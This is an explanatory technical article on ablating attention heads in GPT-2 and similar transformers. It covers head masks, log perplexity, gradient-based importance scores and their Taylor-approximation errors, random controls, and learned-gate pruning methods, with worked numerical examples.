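# Ablating attention heads in GPT-2: how importance rankings are built and how masking raises perplexity

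## Attention heads, masking and log perplexity in GPT-2

Attention heads are the parallel units that move information from one word to another in a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in four sizes in 2019, has between 144 and 1,200 heads, depending on its size. To find out what a head contributes, researchers ablate it, which means removing its contribution while the model runs, and measure how much worse the model predicts text. They can also switch off one head after another to see how fast the model gets worse and whether the order matters.

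Ranking heads is pointless if the order in which they are masked makes no difference, because the heads are then more or less interchangeable. But if the order makes a large difference, a good ranking contains information about what the model depends on, and an engineer could also use it to make the model smaller. Testing this requires a way to switch off a head cleanly, a measure of prediction error and a fair comparison.

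### What a head computes

GPT-2 works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *GPT-2*, the reference page for the model in Hugging Face's widely used software library, lists a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a maximum input of 1,024. At every position in the input, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

To predict the next token, GPT-2 keeps one vector (a list of numbers) per position, 768 numbers long in the smallest model. The vector starts out representing the token and its place in the sequence, and each layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. Each layer has an attention part, which contains the heads, followed by a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. So only attention can move information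 from an earlier token to a later one. With every head off, GPT-2 would have to predict the next token from the current token and its position alone.

In the smallest model, one head does the following at each position:

1. It takes the residual stream vector after layer normalisation, a step that rescales the vector to a standard mean and spread. All heads in a layer share this input.
2. Three learned matrices turn the vector into a query, a key and a value, each 64 numbers long.
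3. The head takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key of every position so far, including its own, and divides each result by 8, the square root of 64. A softmax function then converts these scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Later positions get no weight, because GPT-2 predicts from left to right.
4. The head multiplies each position's value by its weight and adds up the results. This is the weighted sum.
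5. A fourth matrix, the output projection, turns the 64 numbers back into 768, and the layer adds them to the residual stream at the current position.

For example, if the dot products at the third token are 16, 8 and 0, the scaled scores are 2, 1 and 0, and the softmax gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so about two thirds of what the head passes on comes from the first token. Elhage and colleagues stress that the weights determine only which positions the information comes from. The value matrix and the output projection determine what the head takes from each position and in what form it arrives.

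Attention weights are easy to plot, but they don't measure a head's importance well. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review the evidence, including a 2019 result by Jain and Wallace that very different attention weights can lead to the same prediction. A large weight also doesn't show whether later layers use the head's output. Both problems are reasons to intervene on the head and measure the outcome instead.

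### Writing the layer as a sum, and masking a term

In standard descriptions of the transformer, the 64-number results from a layer's twelve heads are stacked into one vector of 768 numbers, which is multiplied by a single output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to adding a separate contribution from each head. If the matrix is divided into twelve blocks, one per head, each head's contribution is its result multiplied by its own block. Software uses the stacked form because it runs faster.

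The sum makes ablation easy to define. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, put a mask variable in front of each term. For a GPT-2 layer with $H$ heads, the residual stream after the attention part is

$$x' = x + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \xi_h \, \mathrm{Att}_h(x), \qquad \xi_h \in \{0, 1\}$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream before the layer, and $\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$ is the output of head $h$ after all five steps. The formula omits a constant vector that GPT-2 also adds in each layer, because it belongs to no single head. When every $\xi_h$ equals 1, this is the original model. Setting $\xi_h = 0$ removes head $h$ at every position in the text. The values of $\xi_h$ for all layers make up the head mask. Replacing a head's output with zero is simplest, but researchers have also used other replacements, such as the head's average output.

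Masking a head does not affect the other heads in the same layer, since they run in parallel on the same input. Every later layer, however, receives a different residual stream and may compute something different. A rise in prediction error after masking therefore combines the loss of the head's direct contribution to the final prediction with the effects of any changes in later layers.

A head mask silences heads without hiding any tokens. It is easy to confuse with an attention mask, which appears in the same software and hides certain tokens from all heads, such as the filler tokens that pad short texts to a common length.

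Masking a head leaves its weights in place, while pruning deletes them. With masking, the computer still calculates the head's queries, keys and values and then multiplies the result by zero, so the model is no smaller or faster, and setting the mask back to 1 restores it exactly. Masking and pruning the same heads give the same predictions, apart from rounding. In the smallest GPT-2, the four matrices of one head hold 4 × 64 × 768 = 196,608 weights, so pruning half the heads would delete about 14 million of the model's roughly 124 million parameters.

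Michel and colleagues measured how much pruning sped up BERT, a transformer that Google built for tasks such as classifying text. With half its heads pruned, BERT processed 17.5% more examples per second in batches of 64, but only 1.9% more when it processed them one at a time. Masking the heads would not have increased the speed in either case. Masking is still more practical for research, because one copy of the model can be used with thousands of different masks.

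For years, Hugging Face's Transformers library accepted a head mask as an input to GPT-2. Version 5 removed head masking and head pruning from the attention layers of most models, according to a summary of the release on joshuaberkowitz.us, and Hugging Face's current GPT-2 page no longer lists a head mask among the model's inputs. Anyone repeating an older experiment now has to install an earlier version or write a few lines of code that intercept the heads' results before the output projection.

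### The four sizes

The layer works the same way in all four models. The models differ in the length of the residual stream vector, the number of heads per layer and the number of layers. The figures below come from Hugging Face's *Pretrained models*, except for the last two columns, which are calculated from the others.

| GPT-2 size | Vector length | Layers | Heads per layer | Total heads | One head's share of the total |
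|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 768 | 12 | 12 | 144 | 0.69% |
| Medium | 1,024 | 24 | 16 | 384 | 0.26% |
| Large | 1,280 | 36 | 20 | 720 | 0.14% |
| XL | 1,600 | 48 | 25 | 1,200 | 0.08% |

In all four sizes of GPT-2, the vector length divided by the number of heads per layer is 64. A head in XL therefore has queries, keys and values of the same length as a head in small, and XL just has more heads. This helps with comparisons between sizes, such as a 2024 experiment that masked ranked heads in all four. But twenty heads are 14% of the total in small and under 2% in XL, so curves for different sizes can look quite different depending on whether the horizontal axis shows the number or the percentage of heads removed.

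Researchers rank heads because GPT-2 has too many to test every combination. Testing each head on its own is feasible, since it takes one evaluation per head, as Kadem and Zheng note, or 144 runs through the test text for small and 1,200 for XL. But small alone has 2^144 possible head masks, a 44-digit number. Michel and colleagues give this as their reason for sorting the heads once and removing them in that order, although this shortcut isn't guaranteed to find the best combination.

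### Perplexity and its logarithm

Michel and colleagues scored BERT by its accuracy on a classification task. For a model like GPT-2, which predicts each token from the ones before it, the usual measure is perplexity. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines it as the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gives to each actual next token. Log perplexity is that average before taking the exponential:

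$$\log \mathrm{PPL} = -\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where $t$ is the number of predicted tokens and $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability of token $i$ given everything before it. The logarithm is the natural one. Higher values mean worse prediction.

Take an invented case. A model receives "The" and has to predict the rest of "The dog chased its tail", one token at a time. It gives the four correct tokens these probabilities:

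| Actual next token | Probability | Negative log |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.125 | 2.079 |
| chased | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| its | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| tail | 0.5 | 0.693 |

The last column adds up to 5.545, so the log perplexity is 5.545 / 4 = 1.386 and the perplexity is exp(1.386) = 4. On average, the model predicts as well as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

Now suppose that masking ten heads halves all four probabilities. Each negative log goes up by 0.693, so log perplexity rises to 2.079 and perplexity to 8. If another ten heads halve the probabilities again, log perplexity goes to 2.773 and perplexity to 16. Ten more give 3.466 and 32. On a chart of log perplexity these points form a straight line. On a chart of perplexity the same points curve upward ever more steeply, and a reader might conclude that the model is collapsing faster and faster, when in fact every batch of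 heads did the same proportional damage. In general, if log perplexity after removing $k$ heads is $a + bk$, then perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(k) = e^{a} \cdot e^{bk}$$

and each further head multiplies perplexity by $e^{b}$. With a slope of 0.01 per head, that is about 1% per head, which compounds to a factor of 2.7 after a hundred heads.

Log perplexity is an average, so it can hide which predictions masking made worse. If masking had left the first three probabilities unchanged and cut "tail" from 0.5 to 0.001, log perplexity would have risen to 2.94 and perplexity to 18.9, all because of one token. A head that matters greatly for a rare kind of prediction can therefore raise log perplexity as much as a head that matters slightly for every prediction. A model that spread its probability evenly over GPT-2's whole vocabulary would have a log perplexity of 10.8, though a badly damaged model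 can do even worse if it is confident and wrong.

Perplexity values from different experiments are often not comparable. One reason is that models may use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. If a model's total negative log probability for a passage is 12, its log perplexity is 3 when the tokenizer splits the passage into four tokens and 2 when it splits it into six. The four GPT-2 sizes share a tokenizer, so this problem only arises in comparisons with other models. Perplexity also depends on the text, because formulaic prose is easier to predict than poetry.

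Context length also affects perplexity but is easier to overlook. GPT-2 can process at most 1,024 tokens at once, so a long text has to be split into pieces, and the first tokens of each piece have almost no context before them. Hugging Face tested GPT-2 large on WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, in two ways. Perplexity was 19.44 with separate pieces of 1,024 tokens, and 16.44 with overlapping pieces that moved forward 512 tokens at a time, which gave most predictions at least 512 earlier tokens of context. Log perplexity therefore differed by 0.17 with no heads masked. The change that masking causes, measured with the same settings before and after, is much safer to interpret than the level.

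Papers also do not always say whether they average log perplexity over tokens or over documents. Suppose a test set has a document of 100 tokens with a log perplexity of 4.0 and one of 900 tokens with a log perplexity of 3.0. The average over tokens is 3.1. The average over documents is 3.5, because the short document counts as much as the long one. Hugging Face's code averages over tokens. Averaging over documents gives more weight to short texts and therefore to predictions with little context, where attention probably has the least information to use.

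### From a ranking to a masking curve

Researchers rank attention heads to decide the order in which to mask them. They give each head an importance score, which estimates how much a task depends on it, and sort all heads in the model by that score. Many scores use gradients, which here measure how strongly the model's error would respond to a small change in a head's mask value. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller and more specific dataset, is a convenient time to collect gradients because training computes them anyway.

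The researchers then mask the heads in ranked order and record log perplexity. Masking the lowest-ranked heads first shows how much of the model is dispensable, while masking the highest-ranked heads first shows how quickly it fails without the heads ranked most important. If the ranking is good, the two curves should be far apart.

This measurement should use held-out text that was not used to train the model or compute the ranking. Otherwise the ranking may look good only because it fits quirks of the text used to compute it. Michel and colleagues took a similar precaution when they chose the single best head in each layer on one dataset and measured the model's performance on another.

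Even on held-out text, a curve of log perplexity against the number of masked heads is hard to interpret without a random control. The control masks the same number of heads chosen at random, preferably several times because draws vary. Suppose masking the 30 lowest-ranked heads of GPT-2 small raises log perplexity by 0.2. If masking 30 random heads raises it by 0.9, the ranking found heads that the model can do without, but if the random increase is also about 0.2, the ranking was no better than random selection.

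Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared ranked with random removal in two versions of Llama-3.1, a much newer model than GPT-2, and found different results on two tasks. They ranked attention heads and feed-forward blocks by how well each one alone predicted the right answer, then zeroed the outputs of the top-ranked ones. In the first task, the models chose the correct definition of a medical term from five options. Accuracy fell from about 75% to the 20% expected from guessing once the top 20 components were removed, but it fell much more gradually when components were removed at random. In the second task, the models judged whether a term was jargon, and accuracy declined slightly and at nearly the same rate under both methods. Keng and Sun suggest that this task relies on many components at once. But the two models scored only 59% and 53% on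 it before any components were removed, and guessing gets 50%, so accuracy had little room to fall under either method.

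## 2019: gradient-based importance scores and the first pruning curves

In 2019 Michel and colleagues proposed an importance score for attention heads that is still a standard baseline. They worked with two models, neither of which was GPT-2. The first was a large English-to-French translation model, whose encoder processes the English sentence and whose decoder produces the French one. It has 6 attention layers within the encoder, 6 within the decoder and 6 from the decoder to the encoder, each with 16 heads, for a total of 288. The researchers scored its translations of news articles with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, and the full model reached 36.05. The second model was BERT, with 144 heads, fine-tuned on MultiNLI. They measured its accuracy in judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

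### Removing each head alone

Michel and colleagues measured each head's effect exactly by masking one head at a time and scoring the model on the whole test set. Only 8 of the 96 encoder heads changed BLEU significantly when masked (p < 0.01). Masking any one of four of these heads lowered BLEU by 0.31 to 0.53 points, and masking any one of the other four raised it by 0.15 to 0.24. With 96 tests at that threshold, chance would produce about one such result. Few of BERT's heads mattered much on their own either.

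Michel and colleagues concluded that most heads are redundant "given the rest of the model". The qualification matters because removing several heads together can do more damage than the sum of their individual effects. In the encoder's first layer, the sixteen single-head effects sum to a loss of 0.40 BLEU, but removing all but the best head lowered BLEU by 1.31. One likely reason is that heads can partly replace each other, so a head looks dispensable while its substitutes remain.

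They repeated this test in every layer, keeping only the best head. BERT's accuracy never fell by more than 0.96 percentage points, and none of the changes was significant. Most layers of the translation model also did well with one head. The largest exception was the last layer of attention from the decoder to the encoder, where BLEU fell by 13.56 points. When they chose the best head on one dataset and tested on another, half of the translation model's layers and all of BERT's still showed no significant loss.

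Michel and colleagues also repeated the single-head removals on text from a different domain, to check whether the same heads mattered there. They tested the translation model on Reddit comments instead of news, and BERT on the "mismatched" part of MultiNLI, an out-of-domain test set. In both models, the effects of removing a head correlated above 0.5 between the two datasets, and the heads with the largest effects tended to be the same. They took this to suggest that the most important heads are "universally" important.

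That seems too strong. A correlation of 0.5 means that one set of effects accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the other. Noise in the many tiny effects probably lowers the correlation, so the true agreement may be better. But the task was the same in both comparisons, and only the kind of text changed. The result supports using a ranking on new text for the same task, but it provides little evidence about whether a ranking from one task works for another.

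Masking removes a head exactly only if the code zeroes the right numbers. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares two ways of zeroing single heads in GPT-2 small on a copying task. Zeroing a head's 64 numbers before the output projection removes that head, while zeroing 64 numbers after the projection removes a mixture of all twelve heads. The effects measured in the two ways had a correlation of 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

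### A score from one backward pass

Removing each head in turn and measuring the effect takes 145 runs through the data for BERT and 289 for the translation model, including one run for the intact model. Michel calls this highly impractical in a 2020 explainer. The importance score estimates the effect of each removal instead.

Let $\mathcal{L}(x;\xi_h)$ be the model's loss on example $x$ when head $h$ has mask value $\xi_h$ and all other heads have mask value 1. For GPT-2 the loss would be the negative log probability of the actual next tokens. The quantity of interest is the average size of the change when the mask goes from 1 to 0:

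$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\mathcal{L}(x;0)-\mathcal{L}(x;1)\right|$$

Although a real mask is either 1 or 0, the formula for the layer also works for values in between, so the loss has a slope with respect to $\xi_h$. A first-order Taylor expansion extends the slope at 1 in a straight line:

$$\mathcal{L}(x;\xi_h)\approx\mathcal{L}(x;1)+(\xi_h-1)\left.\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial\xi_h}\right|_{\xi_h=1}$$

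At $\xi_h=0$ the estimated change is minus the slope. Taking its absolute value and averaging over examples gives the importance score:

$$I_h=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\left.\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial\xi_h}\right|_{\xi_h=1}\right|$$

The mask multiplies the head's output, so by the chain rule the slope is the dot product of that output with the gradient of the loss with respect to it:

$$I_h=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\mathrm{Att}_h(x)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial\mathrm{Att}_h(x)}\right|$$

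Suppose a head's output at one position is (2, −1) and the gradient there is (0.1, 0.3). The dot product is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and its absolute value, 0.1, is what this example contributes to the score. A head scores high if its output is large in a direction that affects the loss, while output in a direction that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing, however large it is.

The second form also shows why the scores take little compute. A forward pass already computes every head's output, and a backward pass, which works back from the loss to compute gradients, produces the gradients for all heads at once. One forward and one backward pass over the data therefore score all 144 heads of BERT, or all 1,200 heads of GPT-2 XL. Michel and colleagues computed the scores on training data for BERT and on news test sets from earlier years for the translation model. They normalised the scores within each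 layer before sorting. In the same year, other researchers trained the mask values instead of estimating the effect of changing them.

The idea was much older than transformers. In the late 1980s, Mozer and Smolensky proposed in *Skeletonization* to compute the relevance of each unit in a small network and remove the least relevant ones. They defined relevance as the error without the unit minus the error with it, and estimated it with a method similar to ordinary backpropagation. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues, 2016) was the direct source of the 2019 score. It derived the same product of output and gradient for feature maps, the units of an image-recognition network. It then compared the resulting rankings with those from actually removing each feature map, on five combinations of network and dataset. With scores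 normalised by layer, the rank correlations were between 0.55 and 0.78, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

### Why the average uses absolute values

Michel and colleagues found the absolute value crucial, because without it positive and negative slopes from different examples cancel. A negative slope means that the head helps on that text, since turning it down would raise the loss, and a positive slope means that it hurts. Suppose a head has slopes of −0.4, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.3 on four texts. The signed average is 0, which would put the head at the bottom of the ranking. The average absolute value is 0.3, which ranks it above a head with a slope of −0.05 on every text, whose average absolute value is 0.05.

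Cancellation is worst in a well-trained model. Changing a head's mask has the same effect as scaling its block of the output projection, which training has already adjusted to lower the average loss. After convergence, a small change in the mask therefore barely changes the average training loss, so the signed average is close to zero for every head, whether or not the model depends on it. Molchanov and colleagues made the same argument for feature maps. They showed that, under simple assumptions, the average absolute value is proportional to the standard deviation of the signed values, so it still differs between units when the signed average is zero. Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method from 1990, avoids this problem by dropping the first-order term and using the curvature of the loss instead.

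$I_h$ estimates the average size of the change in loss, ignoring its sign, whereas a log perplexity curve shows the average signed change. If removing a head raises the loss by 0.3 on half the texts and lowers it by 0.3 on the other half, log perplexity stays the same, but the head may still score 0.3. A helpful head and a harmful one can also get the same score. The four encoder heads whose removal improved BLEU could well have high scores, in which case a procedure that prunes low-scoring heads first would keep them.

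Molchanov and colleagues found some evidence that ignoring the sign still works better for pruning. They measured exactly how removing each of the 4,224 feature maps changed the loss in a network fine-tuned to recognise bird species. Accuracy on the training images stayed higher when they first pruned the maps whose removal changed the loss least, in either direction, than when they first pruned those whose removal lowered it most. They suggest that large changes, even ones that look beneficial alone, make the network unstable as they accumulate.

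A head's effects at different positions in a text can cancel despite the absolute value. In GPT-2 one mask value applies to every position, so the slope for a text is a sum over its positions, and the absolute value is taken only after that sum. A head that helps at one token and hurts equally at another gets a score of 0 for that text. Effects can also cancel between texts if the software differentiates the summed loss of a whole batch before taking the absolute value. Multiplying outputs by gradients separately for each text avoids cancellation between texts.

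### Where the straight line goes wrong

The explainer calls the first-order estimate a "rough approximation". The slope at mask value 1 describes what happens when someone turns the head down slightly, but ablation turns it off completely. Suppose that on every text the loss rises by

$$0.05\,(1-\xi_h)+0.45\,(1-\xi_h)^2$$

when the mask has value $\xi_h$. The size of the slope at $\xi_h=1$ is 0.05, so the head's score is 0.05.

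| Mask value | Estimated rise in loss | Actual rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.0095 |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.1375 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

Removing the head raises the loss by 0.5, ten times the estimate of 0.05. For a language model, that multiplies perplexity by 1.65 instead of the predicted 1.05. The error can also change the ranking. Suppose a second head has a score of 0.08 and the loss does follow a straight line as that head is masked. The second head ranks above the first, although removing it does less than a sixth of the damage. A procedure that masks the lowest scores first would therefore mask the more important head before the less important one.

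Interpretability researchers call the same first-order estimate attribution patching. It multiplies the gradient by the difference between a component's current output and a replacement. When the replacement is zero, the absolute value of the result is Michel and colleagues' score for one example. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error of these estimates by comparing them with exact interventions on GPT-2 small. They used sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". When they replaced outputs with zeros, the median error was 13.2%. Adding the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, which is the 0.45 in the example above, reduced it to 2.2% but made the computation about 2.8 times slower for GPT-2 small.

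A median of 13% is quite good for a ranking, but the estimate is much less accurate for some heads. Zhang and Wang describe a head in GPT-2 small that detects repeated words. Its true effect was 0.765 but its estimated effect was 0.174, so it dropped from 7th to 27th place among 144 heads. Adding the second-order term raised the estimate to 0.404 and the head to 12th place. In this case they replaced the head's output with its output on a sentence with swapped names, not with zero. In the same test, 8 of the estimate's top 10 heads were in the true top 10.

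Zhang and Wang also suggest distrusting an estimate when the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate exceeds 0.3. This ratio was 1.32 for the repeated-word head, and it would be 0.45 / 0.05 = 9 for the invented head in the table.

They found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the change, and very little from curvature at the component itself. This fits with *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), which describes two ways the estimate can miss an important component. One is saturation. If an attention weight is close to 0 or 1, the slope is nearly flat, even though a large change in its inputs could move it a lot. The other is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the prediction and its indirect effect through later layers. When the two nearly offset each other, a small error in estimating either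 one can make a substantial total look close to zero.

The estimate can also be too high. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports estimates that were about twice as large as the true effects and only weakly correlated with them (R² = 0.27). Those figures are for single connections between components, so they don't apply directly to whole heads.

There is a theoretical case for the score as well. Choi, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy Meets Importance*, derived an upper limit on the rise in average loss after masking a set of heads $S$:

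$$\Delta\mathcal{L}\le\sum_{h\in S}I_h+\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{h\in S}\lVert A_h\rVert^2$$

$A_h$ is the head's output before the output projection, and $\beta$ bounds the curvature of the loss. Removing the heads with the lowest scores minimizes the first sum, which Choi and colleagues argue is usually the larger one. However, to compute $\beta$ they treat the output projection as if it led directly to the model's final output. This ignores the later layers, where Zhang and Wang found most of the error. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that in 2025 Sharkey and colleagues listed the adequacy of the first-order approximation as an open problem.

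### Pruning in ranked order

Michel and colleagues ranked all heads in each model by these scores and removed them from the lowest up, 10% of the total at a time, without retraining. They looked for the point where the test score began to fall noticeably. In an appendix, they did the same for BERT on three more tasks: judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC) and whether a film review is positive (SST-2).

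| Model and task | Share of heads removed before a noticeable loss | Number of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, English to French | 20% | about 58 of 288 |
| BERT, MultiNLI | 40% | about 58 of 144 |
| BERT, CoLA | up to 50% | 72 of 144 |
| BERT, MRPC | up to 50% | 72 of 144 |
| BERT, SST-2 | up to 60% | about 86 of 144 |

Beyond these points the scores dropped sharply. Neither of the two main models could be reduced to one head per layer without a large drop in score, even though many layers could be when pruned on their own.

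A Taylor expansion for several heads suggests why the damage can accelerate as more heads are masked. The scores include only each head's first-order effect. Masking $k$ heads together also adds a second-order term for each head and each pair of heads. With 58 heads, there are 1,653 pairs, and the ranking contains no information about the interactions within them.

The loss may also have risen where these curves are flat. If the probability of the right answer falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the model still picks that answer, so accuracy doesn't change, but the loss on that example rises from 0.11 to 0.51. A log perplexity curve for GPT-2 would reflect such increases, so it could start to climb much earlier than an accuracy curve.

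Michel and colleagues also pruned in the order given by exact single-head removal, but the gradient score gave better results. This is surprising because the score is meant to approximate exact removal, and because they measured the exact effects on the same test sets they used for the curves, which should have favoured the exact order. *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) reports a similar pattern. Ranking heads by the change in accuracy after removing each one did much worse than a gradient-based attribution score, which performed about as well as the Taylor score.

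The measure of importance probably explains much of this. The exact rankings were based on changes in BLEU or accuracy, and accuracy changes only when an answer flips between right and wrong. Most single-head effects were too small to distinguish from noise, so much of the exact order was probably arbitrary. The gradient score uses the loss, which responds to every example. If the exact order also started with heads whose removal improved BLEU or accuracy, it may have run into the instability that Molchanov and colleagues saw with signed effects. The comparison therefore shows that the gradient score beats a noisy form of exact removal, but not that it beats an exact measurement of the absolute change in loss.

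The 2019 curves had no random control. Choi and colleagues supplied one when they pruned fine-tuned BERT models again, by the gradient score and at random:

| Share of heads removed | MultiNLI, gradient score | MultiNLI, random | CoLA, gradient score | CoLA, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.6 | 84.6 | 76.7 | 76.7 |
| 10% | 84.0 | 82.6 | 77.2 | 75.3 |
| 30% | 82.3 | 75.2 | 73.2 | 69.0 |
| 50% | 78.7 | 67.3 | 59.5 | 61.0 |

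On MultiNLI the ranking is clearly informative, and its advantage over random removal grows from 1.4 points to 11.4. But random removal also does little harm at 10%, so a flat start to a pruning curve is better evidence that the model can tolerate losing some heads than that the ranking is good. On CoLA the ranking helps up to 30% but does slightly worse than random removal at 50%, the level at which Michel and colleagues had still seen no noticeable loss.

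Choi and colleagues attribute the sharp drop to removing low-scoring heads that focus on decisive words, such as the emotional words in a film review. Their score adds a measure of how concentrated each head's attention is, and with 50% of heads pruned, it raised the average over eight tasks from 79.5 to 81.4. But their direct evidence for this explanation is the attention patterns on one misclassified example, and attention weights are a poor measure of what a head contributes.

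In the translation model, the number of heads that could be pruned depended on the type of attention. When Michel and colleagues pruned only encoder-decoder attention, translation quality collapsed once more than 60% of those heads were gone. When they pruned only the encoder's self-attention or only the decoder's, BLEU was still around 30 with 20% of those heads left. GPT-2 has no encoder, so its heads most resemble the decoder's self-attention heads. But the translation model's decoder could still get information about the source sentence through encoder-decoder attention, while GPT-2 can move information between positions only through its self-attention heads.

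Michel and colleagues also asked when during training the differences between heads appear. They trained a smaller German-to-English model and repeated the pruning experiment after successive epochs (passes through the training data). After the first two epochs, BLEU fell roughly in proportion to the share of heads removed. They took this as a sign that most heads were about equally important. From the tenth epoch on, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85 to 90% of the original BLEU. They concluded that the important heads emerge early in training, but not immediately. However, the early curves would look much the same if the heads already differed but the gradient score ranked them poorly because the model was barely trained.

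## From 2019: learned gates and group ablation as ways to rank heads

The gradient score and single-head removal both judge a head while its possible substitutes are still on. Suppose that heads A and B in GPT-2 do the same job, and that masking them raises log perplexity by

$$0.4\,(1-\xi_A)(1-\xi_B)$$

The penalty is 0 for masking either head alone but 0.4 for masking both. The slope for each head is also 0 as long as the other is fully on, so both methods rank A and B at the bottom. Masking the lowest-ranked heads first therefore removes both almost immediately.

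Researchers have tried two ways around this. One is to give every head a gate, a trainable mask value, so that minimizing the loss selects a set of heads that work together. The other is to remove random groups of heads many times and infer each head's effect from the results.

### A price on open gates

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, trained gates on translation models with 144 heads: 48 in the encoder, 48 in the decoder and 48 from the decoder to the encoder. They wanted to minimise the translation loss plus a fixed penalty for each open gate. But the number of open gates provides no useful gradient for training, because it stays the same when a gate moves from 0.8 to 0.7 and changes only when the gate reaches exactly 0.

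So they made each gate random. For every training batch, the software draws a number between 0 and 1, stretches the range slightly so that some draws land below 0 or above 1, and clips those to exactly 0 or 1. Training can shift this distribution, called Hard Concrete, towards either end. The penalty then adds up the probabilities that the gates are not 0:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\phi)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta,\phi)+\lambda\sum_{h}\bigl(1-P(g_h=0\mid\phi_h)\bigr)$$

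Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $g_h$ for the gate of head $h$, $\phi_h$ for the parameters of that gate's distribution and $\lambda$ for the penalty on an open gate. A gate open in 90% of draws adds a penalty of $0.9\lambda$. Roughly, training keeps a head if closing its gate would raise the loss by more than $\lambda$, given the gates still open. With $\lambda$ below 0.4, training would close A or B but not both.

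Voita and colleagues started from a fully trained model and kept training the encoder along with its gates. They froze the decoder so that it could not compensate for the pruned heads. By the end, nearly every gate was almost always 0 or almost always 1, so each training run produced an ordinary head mask. Larger penalties on open gates left fewer heads. On WMT, a standard translation dataset, 10 of the 48 encoder heads were enough to stay within 0.15 BLEU of the full English-to-Russian model. On subtitles, which have much shorter sentences, 4 heads were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU.

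They then put gates on all 144 heads. For comparison, they also trained models from scratch with the same heads in each layer:

| Heads kept (encoder / decoder / decoder to encoder) | Total | BLEU after pruning | BLEU from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 / 48 / 48 | 144 | – | 29.6 |
| 14 / 31 / 30 | 75 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
| 12 / 21 / 25 | 58 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| 8 / 13 / 15 | 36 | 29.06 | 28.56 |
| 5 / 9 / 12 | 26 | 28.90 | 28.41 |

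During training, the gates closed encoder heads first. With 75 heads left, the encoder had 14 and the decoder's self-attention still had 31. Voita and colleagues say the decoder's self-attention heads, which are the closest match to GPT-2's, work mainly as a language model for the target language. So the best-known result, the removal of 38 of 48 encoder heads with a loss of 0.15 BLEU, comes from the part of the model that is less like GPT-2.

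Many of the surviving encoder heads had recognisable functions. Positional heads put their largest attention weight on the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time. Syntactic heads linked words such as a verb and its subject at least 10% more accurately than a guess based on the usual distance between them. One head in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence. All these functions were still present with 17 encoder heads left.

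As heads were removed, some of their functions moved to the remaining ones; positional heads, for instance, began to track syntax as well. The encoder's weights were still changing while the gates closed, so the final mask shows which heads are enough for a retrained encoder. Finding which heads the original encoder depended on requires training the gates while the model's weights are frozen.

### Fixing the number of heads

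The penalty weight $\lambda$ controls the number of surviving heads only indirectly. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2021), in *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads*, tried Voita and colleagues' gates on BERT and found them hard to control. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.0009 to 0.0014 cut the number of heads from 30 to 11. Some increases in $\lambda$ left more heads open, and no value kept more than 117 of the 144.

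Their own method keeps exactly $K$ heads, where the user chooses $K$. Each head has a trainable weight, and the software adds random noise to it to get a score $r_h^{(1)}$. Simply picking the $K$ highest scores would give no gradients, so Li and colleagues replace the choice with $K$ rounds of softmax:

$$g_h^{(k)}=\frac{\exp(r_h^{(k)}/\tau)}{\sum_{h'}\exp(r_{h'}^{(k)}/\tau)},\qquad r_h^{(k+1)}=r_h^{(k)}+\log\bigl(1-g_h^{(k)}\bigr),\qquad g_h=\sum_{k=1}^{K}g_h^{(k)}$$

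Each round distributes a total of 1 over all heads, most of it to the head with the highest score. The logarithm then lowers the score of any head that just received a large share, so a different head gets the most in the next round. After $K$ rounds the gates add up to $K$. The temperature $\tau$ falls during training, which moves each gate towards 0 or 1.

Li and colleagues also compared learned gates with the gradient score. They froze models already trained on the task, then used one more epoch either to learn gates or to compute gradient scores. With 24 of BERT's 144 heads left, accuracy on MultiNLI was above 70% with learned gates and below 50% with the gradient score. In a translation model with 24 of 72 heads left, BLEU was above 20 with gates and about 0 with the gradient score. They recomputed the gradient scores after every few removals, which should help with pairs like A and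 B because the slope for B rises to 0.4 once A is gone, but this evidently wasn't enough to close the gap.

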